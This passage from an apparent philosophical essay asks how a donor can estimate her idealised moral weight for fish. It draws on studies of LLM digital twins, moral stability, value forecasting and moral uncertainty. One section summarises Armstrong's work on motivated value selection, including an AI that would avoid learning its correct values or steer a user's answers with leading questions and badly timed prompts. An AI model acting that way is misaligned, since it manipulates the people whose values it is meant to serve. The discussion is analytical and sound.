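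Newer models given more information do seem to capture something about the individual. A later version of the study by Park and colleagues uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and combines the interviews with survey answers. In a sample of 200 participants, these simulations matched their own person's answers on 73% of questions and a generic simulation's answers on 64%. Simulations given only demographic facts matched their person on 61% and the generic simulation on 75%. The participants agreed with themselves 80% of the time.

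The improvement did not extend to five economic games in which participants chose, for example, how much money to share with another player. No simulation based on written descriptions predicted these choices more closely than the group's average did. What Dana says about generosity may therefore not predict well how much she would give up for a fish.

The later version also looks at how the model found its answers. The interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and for another four in ten it contained information the model could reason from. For instance, the model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. To predict Dana's endpoint, the model would have to rely on inference alone.

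### When a twin knows more than its person

Digital twins often contain knowledge that the people they imitate lack. Toubia and colleagues showed participants a high or low number, which usually influences people's guesses, and then asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Nearly 99% of the twins correctly answered 54, and the high or low number had no effect on their answers.

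This is a fault in a twin meant to predict Dana's present answers, but it could be an advantage in one meant to estimate her idealised values. Toubia and colleagues ask whether twins are "improved" humans. If a twin reproduced Dana's values but not her ignorance, its answers would be evidence of what she would think with better information.

The twins' values also differ from people's. In one question, a flu had a 10% chance of killing anyone who caught it, and a vaccine that prevented it had a 5% chance of killing anyone who took it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. Many who refused may have reasoned badly about the odds. But others may believe that causing a death by acting is worse than failing to prevent one, and some people keep that belief after a lifetime of philosophy. If a twin accepts the vaccine on behalf of someone with this belief,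 it replaces one of that person's values with a different one.

On immigration, about 45% of participants supported increased deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. It would take more evidence to show that the twins were correcting the participants' ignorance. If Dana's twin gave fish a higher weight than she does, the difference might come from research about pain in fish, or just from views common in its training text. She could ask it for reasons and check them herself, as she did with the deckhand, but she should not treat the higher weight as a forecast of her endpoint.

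### Relatives who predict a patient's choices

Doctors face a related problem when they need to know which treatment an unconscious patient would have chosen, and they often ask a relative. Researchers can test relatives' accuracy by asking patients who can still answer what they would choose in imaginary cases, and separately asking their relatives to predict those choices. Relatives are wrong often enough that ethicists have looked for alternatives. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as their writing and earlier treatment decisions, to predict what the patient would want.

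A model that predicts a patient's treatment choice succeeds if it matches the choice the patient would make if they could be asked. If a patient would have refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds, a prediction that he would refuse is correct, whether or not his faith would survive long reflection. Many people would object to a doctor who overruled him because a model had forecast that he would eventually lose his faith.

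Dana's position is different because she asked for the forecast herself and can ignore it. Her sister, or a model trained on her messages, might predict very accurately what she would order in a restaurant. That wouldn't show that either could predict how her views would change if she spent a year studying fish.

### From present answers to considered ones

A forecaster can score well on considered judgements without predicting any changes of mind. Suppose Dana answers 40 yes-or-no moral questions quickly, then studies each one for a week and changes 10 of her answers. A forecaster who repeats her quick answers gets 30 right, an accuracy of 75%. A model predicts that she will change 12 answers, but she changes only 6 of those, and the model misses the 4 other changes she makes. It therefore makes 10 mistakes and also scores 75%.

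Only the model gives Dana any information about the effect of reflection. She changes her mind half the time when it predicts a change, and one time in seven when it does not. To tell the model apart from someone who repeats her quick answers, researchers need both her quick and her considered judgements, and must score the changes separately. Tests against answers given in a single sitting cannot distinguish the two. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) similarly argues that users' ratings of AI systems at one moment may not match what they conclude after acting on the advice.

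Some researchers have begun to test models on changes of opinion, though over much shorter periods than Dana has in mind. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compares in which direction and how far people and simulated people change their answers after receiving the same balanced information. On questions about groups they regard as outsiders, people became more moderate, while GPT-5.1's answers moved the opposite way.

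In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), participants rated their position on a topic before and after reading comments about it. The researchers gave an LLM each participant's profile, starting position and the same comments, and asked it to predict the new position. LLMs struggled to simulate how participants updated their beliefs.

The test that comes closest to forecasting a deliberation uses a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which a panel of South Koreans deliberated about two nuclear reactors and answered surveys at several stages. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built simulated participants from the first survey answers of 498 real respondents and put them through a simulated version of the poll. The simulations reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions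 changed.

Jang and colleagues also investigated why simulated people change their minds. They placed six of them in a discussion, with three on each side of a policy question, and let each speak three times. Depending on the question, between 35% and 50% changed sides. In a control version, each simulated person saw only their own earlier speeches. For five of the six language models tested, hearing other people's arguments made little difference, since the isolated speakers ended with almost the same division of opinion as those in a discussion.

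The simulated people's starting opinions often made little difference either. With the main model, groups that began entirely on one side, entirely on the other, or evenly divided ended close together on six of seven questions. In *w* = *R*(*p*, *s*), the endpoint hardly depended on *p*, the person the model was supposed to imitate. If Dana's simulated self changed its mind after a long discussion, the change might reveal more about the language model than about her. A one-line reminder of their starting positions sharply reduced how many simulated people changed sides, but this does not show that the model predicted real changes of mind any better.

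Even a correct forecast for a group can be wrong for many of its members. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined three large deliberative polls and found that participants changed position relative to one another, so adding the group's average change to each person's first answer would have given many wrong predictions.

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, tests forecasts of what one person would value after years of reflection. Researchers could run a shorter test in which they seal a model's forecast for each of a few hundred people, give those people a year to study a moral question, and then compare the forecasts with their conclusions.

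Suppose such a study included people who, like Dana, half believed that equal pain counts equally. Among those who adopted the principle by the end of the year, the model had predicted this for 60%. Among the rest, it had wrongly predicted it for 45%. If the model now predicts that Dana will adopt the principle, her chance of doing so rises from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.45) = 0.18 / 0.495 ≈ 0.36,

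and her estimate rises from 0.33 to about 0.38. No one has measured these rates, so she has no basis for the adjustment and keeps 0.33.

### Whether more reasoning by the model would help

A language model can write as much argument in a few minutes as a person could in hours. If writing it affected the model's answers the way long thought affects a person's, Dana could have her twin argue with itself about fish and then read its conclusion.

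*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values that models express in short and long answers. The researchers gave models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps helping himself to food in the kitchen. For the short answers, each model chose one of two actions, and the researchers inferred from its choices how strongly it favoured values such as honesty or privacy. For the long answers, each model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, beginning with those that appealed to the values it preferred most.

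The values inferred from short answers correlated only weakly with those inferred from long answers. Among the long answers, rankings based on 5 arguments agreed less with those based on 10 and 20 than those two agreed with each other. Training the models to follow human preferences made them somewhat more consistent overall.

Some of the disagreement between short and long answers may come from how they were measured. Choosing an action is different from putting arguments in order, and a person who values honesty most might still mention privacy first because it is easier to explain. The models were also small by current standards, at roughly seven to nine billion parameters each. But the results do not support the idea that a model's first answer is a rough version of its longer one.

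Nair and Wang varied only the number of arguments, not how long the model reasoned before it answered, so the better agreement between 10 and 20 arguments doesn't show that a model's views become more stable with more thought. The models were also expressing their own preferences, not imitating anyone's. Even if longer reasoning led a model to stable values, Dana would still need evidence that she would reach the same ones.

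Instructions to think again can introduce bias. The prompt in *Think Again!* (2025) tells a model to reconsider an earlier answer and includes examples of how to do so. In one example, the answer to a question about higher taxes for high earners changes from a slight increase to a significant one. A model that tends to copy examples may therefore change its own answers more often, or move them towards stronger positions, without finding a better argument.

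Dana could test her digital twin on her own past. After removing any hints of what came later, she could give it only her letters and diaries from before she was twenty-five and ask what she would come to believe after ten more years of reading. She could then compare its answer with what she believed at thirty-five. This test would be much more informative than asking the model to predict her present answers, but she has only one past to test it on, and that past contains few big changes of mind.

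### Training on old surveys and testing on later ones

Surveys allow a similar test on whole populations. Society in Silico's *Simulating Values*, a chapter of an online book about simulation, proposes training models on surveys from past decades and checking whether they can predict later ones. For example, a model trained only on data up to 1996 would have to predict American attitudes in 2021. If models passed such tests, researchers could project values forward by a century and use the result to set goals for AI systems. Since people might continue to disagree, these goals would include a range of values and the share of the population holding each.

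An ordinary language model has already read about the years after 1996, so a fair test needs either a model trained only on older text or a forecast of something that has not happened yet. The experiment in the chapter takes the second approach on a small scale. It gave GPT-4o the history of 17 General Social Survey questions up to 2021 and asked for the figures in 2024. The average errors were

| Method | Average error in percentage points |
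|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.8 |
| Continuing the past trend in a straight line | 7.2 |
| Repeating the historical average | 10.6 |

According to the chapter, the model did 2.2 times better than the baselines, but this is true only of the historical average, which is a poor forecast for any attitude that has been changing for decades. The model did 1.5 times better than a straight line. The comparison omits another simple baseline, repeating the most recent figure, which could be hard to beat over three years.

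The model's prediction ranges were also too narrow, so the researcher widened them by 21% to fit the results. Its most striking mistake was about same-sex relations. By the chapter's figures, the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with them rose from 11% in 1973 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 55% in 2024, although every method had predicted a further rise. According to the chapter, a change in how the survey was conducted could explain part of the fall.

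The long-range projections for the same question are harder to accept. They give an 80% chance that the share will be between 49% and 75% in 2030, and between 69% and 91% in 2100. The later range is narrower. Society in Silico argues that long-term trends may be easier to predict because younger generations keep their views as they replace older ones. This might justify some confidence about the direction of change, but seventy more years of unforeseen events should make the range wider.

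### A change in values that nobody reflected on

The replacement of generations can also change a society's values without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30% of people born before 1980 and 70% of those born later support a law to stun fish before slaughter, and that everybody keeps the same opinion for life. When the younger group makes up a quarter of adults, support is

0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40.

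When it makes up three quarters, support is

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60.

A model could predict this increase perfectly without providing evidence that reflection leads people to support the law. The younger group's views don't show what Dana would think after more reflection. Surveying the same people repeatedly avoids this confusion, because any change recorded is a change in somebody's opinion.

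Society in Silico describes value forecasting as predicting moral change, not finding moral truth, but then treats a long enough forecast as an answer to what humanity would want after reflection. A forecast can answer that question only if reflection causes most of the change. Advertising, war, wealth and the wish to fit in also change values. A good forecast of people's actual values has to include all of these influences, while a forecast of their idealised values has to leave out those they would reject as distortions.

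Suppose a reliable model predicts that in fifty years people like Dana will have raised their conditional weight for fish from 0.1 to 0.4. If researchers could trace 0.1 of the increase to new discoveries about fish and the other 0.2 to a fashion among celebrities, Dana would have a reason to move to 0.2 but not to 0.4. If cheap substitutes for fish caused part of the increase, she would have to decide whether people had lost a selfish motive for ignoring fish or just no longer had to give anything up for them. She would need to know why people changed their minds to use the forecast at all, and most surveys record the change but not its causes.

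## How reliable the estimates are

Dana's estimate of her idealised weight for fish is now 0.33. It could be wrong because she has mispredicted how she would respond to the evidence and arguments in a given run. Even if she knew herself perfectly, two runs of the same reflection procedure might end at different weights, and no single number could match both. Several defensible procedures, such as HCH or ten copies of her thinking for a thousand years, would also lead her to different conclusions.

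Only the misprediction is ordinary forecasting error, which better evidence about Dana should reduce. Better evidence about variation between runs would show her how widely the endpoints scatter, but would not reduce the scatter. If the procedures disagree, she has to decide which ones count, and that is partly a decision about what she values.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose Dana assumes that fish feel pain and holds every other fact about them fixed, so any difference between endpoints comes from how she reflects. She considers two procedures, a year of thinking alone and a year of discussion with friends, and imagines two runs of each. (The weights are well below 0.33 to keep the arithmetic simple.)

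| Procedure | One run | Another run | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| Discussion | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If she trusts the procedures equally, the variance within procedures is the average of the last column, 0.00145. The two procedures' averages each lie 0.04 from the overall mean of 0.06, so the variance between procedures is 0.04² = 0.00160. The total is

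0.00145 + 0.00160 = 0.00305,

and slightly more than half of it comes from the choice of procedure.

Dana does not know these endpoints. If she forecasts 0.09, her expected squared error is

(0.09 − 0.06)² + 0.00145 + 0.00160 = 0.00395.

If she knew herself better, she could forecast 0.06 and remove the first term, which is less than a quarter of the total. To remove more, she would have to know the circumstances of the run or choose a procedure.

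The split also depends on how much she trusts each procedure. If she gave 90% of her trust to thinking alone, the variance between procedures would fall to about 0.0006 and the variance within them would rise to about 0.0023, even though she had learned nothing new about either procedure.

Two runs of each procedure are also very few. If the four endpoints are a sample from many possible runs, the gap of 0.08 between the averages has a standard error of about 0.054. Chance could easily produce such a gap even if both procedures lead to the same weight on average.

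### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky (2004) had earlier named some related problems in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

Spread describes cases in which what a person would want after idealisation is unpredictable, intractable or random. One example is a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The uncertainty might come from quantum randomness, from a fixed fact that nobody knows, or from a calculation too long to finish. Spread therefore covers both forecasting error and variation between runs of the idealisation. Dana has reason to distinguish the two, because she can investigate unknown facts about herself but can't find out the result of a chance event that hasn't happened yet.

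A person's wishes are muddled if they contradict themselves, as when someone would not want a banana once they had one, but would complain indignantly if they didn't get it. Dana's wishes would be muddled if she would regret neglecting the humans whenever she helped the trout, and vice versa. The variance would not show this, since every run could end in the same contradiction.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the endpoint to the present person, and how firm the steps towards it were. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the endpoint after an explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. The principle that equal pain counts equally is fairly close to Dana, who already half believes it. An estimate with low variance can still be distant,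 because all her runs could agree on something she cannot understand.

### The same question on different days

Researchers can measure how much a person's moral judgments vary by asking the same question repeatedly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each person answered the same questions in ten sessions, in varied order. Participants changed their answers to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time.

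In a larger study of this kind, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants chose between patients in 60 pairs, who differed in features such as dependent children, years of life gained, past drinking and violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. People who answered more slowly or relied on more features were also less consistent, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

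These figures limit how accurate predictions can be. A forecaster who knew everyone's usual answer and always predicted it would still be wrong 6% to 20% of the time. To do better, the forecaster would have to know what makes a person answer differently on a particular day.

The real limit may be lower, because Keswani and colleagues identify the usual answer after seeing all the responses. Suppose a participant sees the same pair six times and answers by tossing a coin. On average, 66% of the answers will match the more frequent one, although nobody could expect to predict more than half of them in advance.

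A similar limit applies to ratings. When psychologists asked people twice, about a week apart, about sacrificing one person to save others, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66. If each rating is a stable opinion plus unrelated daily noise, even a forecaster who knew the stable opinions exactly would reach a correlation of only √0.66 ≈ 0.81 with a single day's ratings.

Whether this limit also applies to Dana's endpoint depends on what causes the instability. Noise would do little harm over a long run, because she could average her answers over many days. If her daily figure varies around a stable weight with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 25 days has a standard error of 0.02. But if the weight itself is changing, averaging over more days doesn't show where it will end.

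There is some evidence for each explanation. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports a test of whether people's moral preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The choices of all 28 people tested were compatible with a single transitive preference and some noise. But this model performed poorly when the researchers set tighter limits on how often people could make errors.

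Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session's answers, and found that models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Noise that was independent from day to day would reduce agreement equally whether sessions were three or twelve days apart, so some participants were probably changing how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or perhaps because they had grown tired of comparing patients on eight features at once. Their choices alone do not show which explanation is right, and only the first would be a step towards idealised values.

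### Runs that settle in different places

Small changes can accumulate if each one affects what a person does next. In an everyday example from Carlsmith, a man meets a partner who loves the Stoics and is interested in cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca, and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else, he would have read other books and made other friends. Carlsmith suspects that more careful reflection could be path-dependent in the same way, even if the person eventually reads every book.

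A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how this could happen. Dana starts with one argument for giving fish a high weight and one against. Each month she adds an argument from a book by an author she has come to trust, so the chance that it favours fish equals the share of her arguments that already do.

After a hundred months, one more argument changes the balance by less than one percentage point, so every run looks settled, but different runs settle at different balances. Given enough time, the final share of arguments in favour of fish is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

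If she instead drew her arguments at random from a large library in which 60% favoured fish, her early draws would not affect the later ones, and every long run would end near 60%. Firm convictions at the start also make the outcome vary less. If the urn starts with ten arguments on each side instead of one, the standard deviation of the final share falls from about 29 percentage points to 11.

Which model is right matters for Christiano's proposal to let deliberation continue until we can expect it to have settled. Under the urn model, each run would stop at a stable answer, but different runs would stop at different answers. Nobody knows whether long moral reflection is more like the urn or the library. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects among philosophers, which point towards the urn, but only over a single session.

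### Why no procedure stands out

Carlsmith argues that no idealisation procedure is clearly the right one, at least if idealised attitudes are supposed to make things valuable. If one were, Dana could accept whatever range of endpoints it produced.

Carlsmith first considers full information. A being that knew and understood everything would be nothing like a well-read human. He imagines a version of himself that has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The patterns compute something humans have no concept for, and they are probably not conscious. The actual Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but his informed self tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

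Carlsmith assumes that he would agree with his informed self if he went through the procedure that created it. He still can't tell whether that self has found something precious or has come to hold values alien to his own. He also asks if anyone deciding whether to put down a dog would consult a version of the dog with a galaxy-sized brain. If that seems absurd, someone who trusts the informed version of a human has to explain what makes humans different.

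The informed self's values might also result from manipulation. Carlsmith gives the examples of a novel that turns readers into egoists and a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in the machine come to regard bliss as the highest good, because it strongly triggers the same kind of reward as travel, good food or love. Someone who now cares more about other things can predict that he would agree with them after using it. He could describe this change as an addiction or as discovering how good bliss is, and idealising subjectivism offers no independent truth about value to settle which description is right.

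Dana might try to tell good procedures from bad ones by the facts alone, without relying on anybody's attitudes. Full information prevents practical mistakes, such as Alfred's attempt to make a robot happy, so it looks neutral, but most cases are harder than his. Giovanni could know everything about drowning children and expensive suits and still have to decide which of his three convictions to give up. Dana's reflective equilibrium likewise depended on how much weight she gave to staying faithful to her starting judgements. She could borrow standards such as simplicity from science, where simple theories are often true, but Carlsmith asks why simplicity should matter in ethics if there is no independent truth for simple theories to match.

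Dana might instead choose the procedure she favours now. But she may be as divided about procedures as she is about fish, trusting quiet study on some days and vivid footage on others. Even if she weren't, Carlsmith sees no reason why her views about procedures should overrule her other views. One of his characters, Harriet, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Both are desires, so giving priority to the second needs a justification. Dana also could not be wrong about the procedure. If it led her to ignore the pain of newborns, she would take this as a reason to distrust it, but she has already agreed that its results are right by definition.

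Dana's remaining option is to use the procedure she would choose after idealisation, but this is circular unless someone has already specified which idealisation to use. Carlsmith compares it to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Dana could require that the person who emerges from a procedure endorse it, but a brainwasher could meet that requirement by turning her into someone who cares only about paperclips and is grateful for the treatment. Adding reviewers for every step, as in Carlsmith's example of the ten copies, does not help because she would still have to decide how many layers of review are enough.

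The argument is strongest against the claim that endpoints constitute what is good relative to a person. A moral realist can avoid the circle by saying that one procedure is better than another because it is more likely to find the moral truth. But the realist has no known moral truths to check the results against, so in practice showing which procedure is better is almost as hard for them.

### Living with several answers

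The choice of procedure would matter less if most reasonable procedures gave the same result. Some people hold that it is rational to assume they do, because if the procedures diverge, all the outcomes are equally justified and nothing is lost. Gloor objects that a person with firm convictions does have something to lose, since they might give up a value they consider worth fighting for because of one procedure's fairly arbitrary result. The assumption is safer for Dana, who has no firm view about fish, than for someone who has campaigned against fish farms for twenty years.

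Another reply is that idealised values may be vague but still settle some questions, just as some people are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, however much they disagreed about other things. Similarly, none of Dana's four imagined runs ended above 0.15, so she could reject equal weight for fish without choosing between thinking alone and discussion. Vagueness is a bigger problem when the endpoints support different decisions, as when three of her runs favoured the trout and one, at 0.00, favoured the humans.

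Christiano suggests taking small steps. A person fixes something obviously wrong with their situation, such as danger or lack of time, and the improved self then decides what to change next. Dana does not need a theory of ideal reflection to know that she judges better after a night's sleep. Because the person has to accept each change before it happens, this avoids the weakness of relying on self-approval afterwards, which a brainwashing victim would also give.

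Christiano concedes that the method loses much of its value once the most obvious problems are gone. Later selves then face the hard question of which idealisation is best. Even simple steps can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires, so no step is entirely neutral. Small errors may also build up. If each monthly step had a 1% chance of introducing a mistake that all later selves would fail to notice, the chance of avoiding every such mistake over ten years would be 0.99^120, or about 30%. Dana could guard against this by occasionally asking whether her original self would accept the result, but she might then reject an insight that takes years to understand.

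### A learner with a stake in the answer

Someone who acts on their values while still learning about them may have a reason to influence what they learn. Armstrong (2015) calls this motivated value selection. His paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows how it arises in agents that learn values from people.

His example is deliberately silly. An agent thinks it equally likely that the right thing to do is to bake cakes or to kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. Without asking, it would cause the deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the cake's is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks, it will do whatever it is told. Suppose it judges the results by its present, divided values. The expected value of asking is then

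0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1,

which is less than 1.5, so it does not ask.

The agent's mistake is to judge its future actions by its present values. If it judged each outcome by the values it would hold in that outcome, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask. This repair fails if the agent can already predict that the answer will be cake. Asking is then worth only 1, because it leads to one cake for certain, while not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent stays undecided until someone tells it the answer. If cakes had been the easier option, the agent would have strongly preferred to ask.

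Something similar went wrong when Dana expected study to raise her figure but kept using 0.005. Armstrong proposes a rule for values that resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle, and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". Let *C*(*u*) be the claim that a set of values *u* is correct. For every action *a* open to the agent,

E[P_later(*C*(*u*)) | *a*] = P_now(*C*(*u*)).

An agent that obeyed the rule and expected to hear "cake" would already be certain of cake, so it would gain nothing by staying silent.

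Armstrong then shows that the rule is too weak. Suppose either cake or death will be easier to produce, so that the agent could make three of the easier one or one of the other, but it does not yet know which is easier. It expects to be told that the harder one is right. Cake and death each keep a probability of 0.5, so the agent satisfies the rule. But hearing the answer would reduce its expected value from 1.5 to 1, so it would again prefer not to know. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold conditional on any fact the agent might learn, but admits that it is unclear how to build such an agent.

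As an alternative, he describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. Whenever its values change, an adjustment to its score cancels whatever it would have gained or lost, so it has no reason to block or encourage the change. It also has no reason to seek out better values, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain by its present standards.

A system that managed Dana's donations while learning how much weight she gives fish could have the same incentive as the cake-or-death agent to influence her answers. If helping trout was cheap, it might show her footage of suffocating fish just before asking how much weight she gives them. Armstrong mentions that an agent could steer people's answers by asking leading questions or by timing questions for when they are tired.

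Dana can bias the estimate herself. If she eats fish twice a week, she may keep postponing research that she expects to make her uncomfortable about it. Every run she steered away from that research could end near the same low weight, so the bias would not show up in her variance, and the agreement between runs would make the estimate look reliable.

### Checks that Dana can make now

To measure variation between runs, Dana can repeat one procedure and change only the order in which she considers things. So far she has gone through her animals once in each order, ending at 0.3 with the chimpanzee first and 0.03 with the wasp first. Suppose she tries each order twice and gets 0.30 and 0.26 with the chimpanzee first, and 0.03 and 0.07 with the wasp first. Repeating an order changes her figure by 0.04, but reversing it changes the average by 0.23, so order is probably the main cause of the variation.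 If repeating an order had changed her figure as much as reversing it did, she would have suspected daily noise, which she can reduce by averaging.

Testing predictions against judgements the forecaster has not seen reveals forecasting error. A friend or a trained model could write down what Dana will conclude about forty moral questions, and keep the predictions sealed until she has studied each question for a week. To interpret the score, she needs to know how consistent she is. Suppose the model is right 76% of the time, and repeated answers suggest that predicting her usual conclusion would have been right 88% of the time. About half of the model's 24% error rate then comes from her own instability, and a better model could avoid the rest. The test does not measure changes that take longer than a week.

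Comparing independent methods can reveal different things, depending on what the methods are trying to estimate. Dana's reading gave a figure of 0.09 and the survey of donors gave 0.073. Both estimated how she would value fish if she knew more, so a large gap would have meant that at least one of them was wrong. Her present figure of 0.33 came from testing her principles against her judgements about cases. The gap between 0.33 and 0.09 may therefore reflect a disagreement between a procedure that adds facts and one that also revises principles, which more accurate forecasting would not remove.

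Agreement between methods is informative only if they could have gone wrong separately. If two methods each have a typical error of 0.04 and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 0.028. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both methods rely on the same painkiller experiment, the average has a typical error of about 0.038, so adding the second method barely reduces the error.

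Dana can check for motivated selection by having a friend choose the material and its order for half of her runs. The friend shouldn't know which charity she hopes to support. If the friend's runs consistently end at a higher weight than the ones Dana arranges herself, she has probably been avoiding material that would raise it.

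## How far to act on the estimate

Dana won't learn her endpoint from these checks before this year's gift is due. Suppose she can fund either a human project worth 40 units, where one unit is the relief of one person's suffering, or a fish project worth 1,000 units multiplied by her weight for fish. The fish project is the better choice if her expected weight for fish is above 0.04.

To see what the answer would be worth to her, start with the simple forecast she made before she heard of the painkiller experiment: a 60% chance that the weight is 0.1 and a 40% chance that it is 0. The fish project is then worth either 100 or nothing. Its expected value is 0.6 × 100 = 60, so she funds the fish. If she could learn the weight first, she would fund the fish at 0.1 and the humans at 0, with an expected value of

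0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76.

Learning the answer is therefore worth up to 16, minus whatever is lost by waiting. All of that value comes from the 40% chance that she would switch to the human project. If waiting would reduce what both projects can achieve, she should wait only when the reduction is less than 16/76, or about 21%. But Dana gives every year, so she can fund the fish project now, study in the meantime, and use what she learns for next year's gift.

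Her present forecast covers a much wider range, with a 10% chance of a weight of 0, 63% of 0.1 and 27% of 1. The fish project is now worth about 333 on average, and knowing the weight would raise the average value of her gift only to 337. That gain is a quarter of what it was before, because there is only a 10% chance that knowing the weight would change her gift.

### When further reflection may mislead

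Reflection rarely gives a certain answer. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord calculate what an uncertain answer is worth to an imaginary foundation with $10 million to spend. For every $100, its leader can either give poor people one extra year of healthy life by preventing malaria, or campaign for farms to keep 3,800 hens outside cages for a year. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions do not matter, and gives a 1% chance to the view that improving one hen's conditions is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life.

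On average, the malaria grant is worth 100,000 healthy years and the hen campaign 38,000. If the hens do matter, which has a 1% chance of being true, the campaign is worth 3.8 million. Knowing for certain whether they matter would be worth 0.01 × (3,800,000 − 100,000) = 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to buy through the malaria charity. She could instead read what philosophers have written about animals, but the value of doing so depends on how often the philosophers are right.

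| Chance that the philosophical literature favours the correct view | Most she should pay to find out what it favours |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | Nothing |

If the estimate were right 70% of the time, a verdict in favour of the hens would raise her probability that they matter only from 1% to 2.3%. The campaign would then be worth about 87,000 years, still less than the malaria grant, so no verdict could change her decision.

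The same thing can happen to Dana. With her simple forecast, a year of study that identified the right weight 80% of the time would be worth 5.6 instead of 16. If it were right less than about 69% of the time, it would be worth nothing for this choice.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people guess how much they will learn by looking at how often study has changed their views and how much it has improved their decisions. Dana's figure has risen from 0.005 to 0.33, which makes study look very valuable. But a person who often changes their mind may be overreacting to each new argument. Dana should take this possibility seriously, since reversing the order of her animals was enough to change her figure tenfold.

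### Why averaging needs a common scale

Like all Dana's averages, these calculations fix a person's value and let a fish's vary, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose fish do feel pain, and Dana thinks there is a 70% chance that a fish's weight is 0.1 and a 30% chance that it is 1. This time the human project is worth 200 units. A river project would do 140 units of good for people, plus 350 units multiplied by the fish's weight for fish.

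If she came to give fish as much weight as people, she might have concluded either that fish matter ten times as much as she had thought or that people matter a tenth as much. Both conclusions give the same ratio between fish and people, but they lead to different averages.

| Project | Value at a weight of 0.1 (70%) | Value at a weight of 1 (30%) | Average if a person's value stays fixed | Average if a fish's value stays fixed |
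|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 200 | 200 | 200 | **146** |
| Fish | 100 | 1,000 | **370** | 100 |
| River | 175 | 490 | 270 | 137 |

(For the last column, every value at a weight of 1 is a tenth as large, because people now matter a tenth as much.)

Dana is fairly sure how much people matter and unsure how much fish do, so she has reason to keep a person's value fixed. But that choice depends on a judgement about what her change of mind would mean, and she cannot get that judgement from the probabilities.

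MacAskill and colleagues give a similar example about dinner. Under ordinary morality, a chicken dinner scores 99 and a vegetarian one scores 10. If animals and people matter equally because animals matter more than ordinary morality holds, the chicken dinner scores −9,900. If they matter equally because people matter less, it scores −0.99. For someone who gives equality a 1% chance, the chicken dinner's expected score is about −1 in the first case and 98 in the second.

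Their general rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. If *p*_*i* is the probability of moral view *i* and *C*_*i*(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* on that view, the expected choiceworthiness of *A* is

*p*_1 × *C*_1(*A*) + *p*_2 × *C*_2(*A*) + …

*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) also defends this rule for cases where it can be applied. Dana's average is a special case in which the views differ only over how much moral weight a fish has.

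Other endpoints may not share a unit. One might include a duty to people nearby that no amount of good elsewhere could outweigh. When views give meaningful scores but share no scale, MacAskill and colleagues adjust the scores to have the same variance on every view, then average them. This method would favour the human project if applied only to Dana's three projects. When views only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking.

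### Bargaining instead of averaging

A moral parliament avoids the need for a common scale. Bostrom (2009) proposed the idea as a rough metaphor, and Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, expecting each option's chance of winning to equal its share of the votes. Even a small group can therefore affect the outcome, which gives the majority a reason to seek a compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so the person never has to act on an option that almost no delegate supported.

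Dana's parliament has 70 delegates for a weight of 0.1 and 30 for a weight of 1. Without a deal, the 70 would vote for the human project and the 30 for the fish. The 70 would value this lottery at

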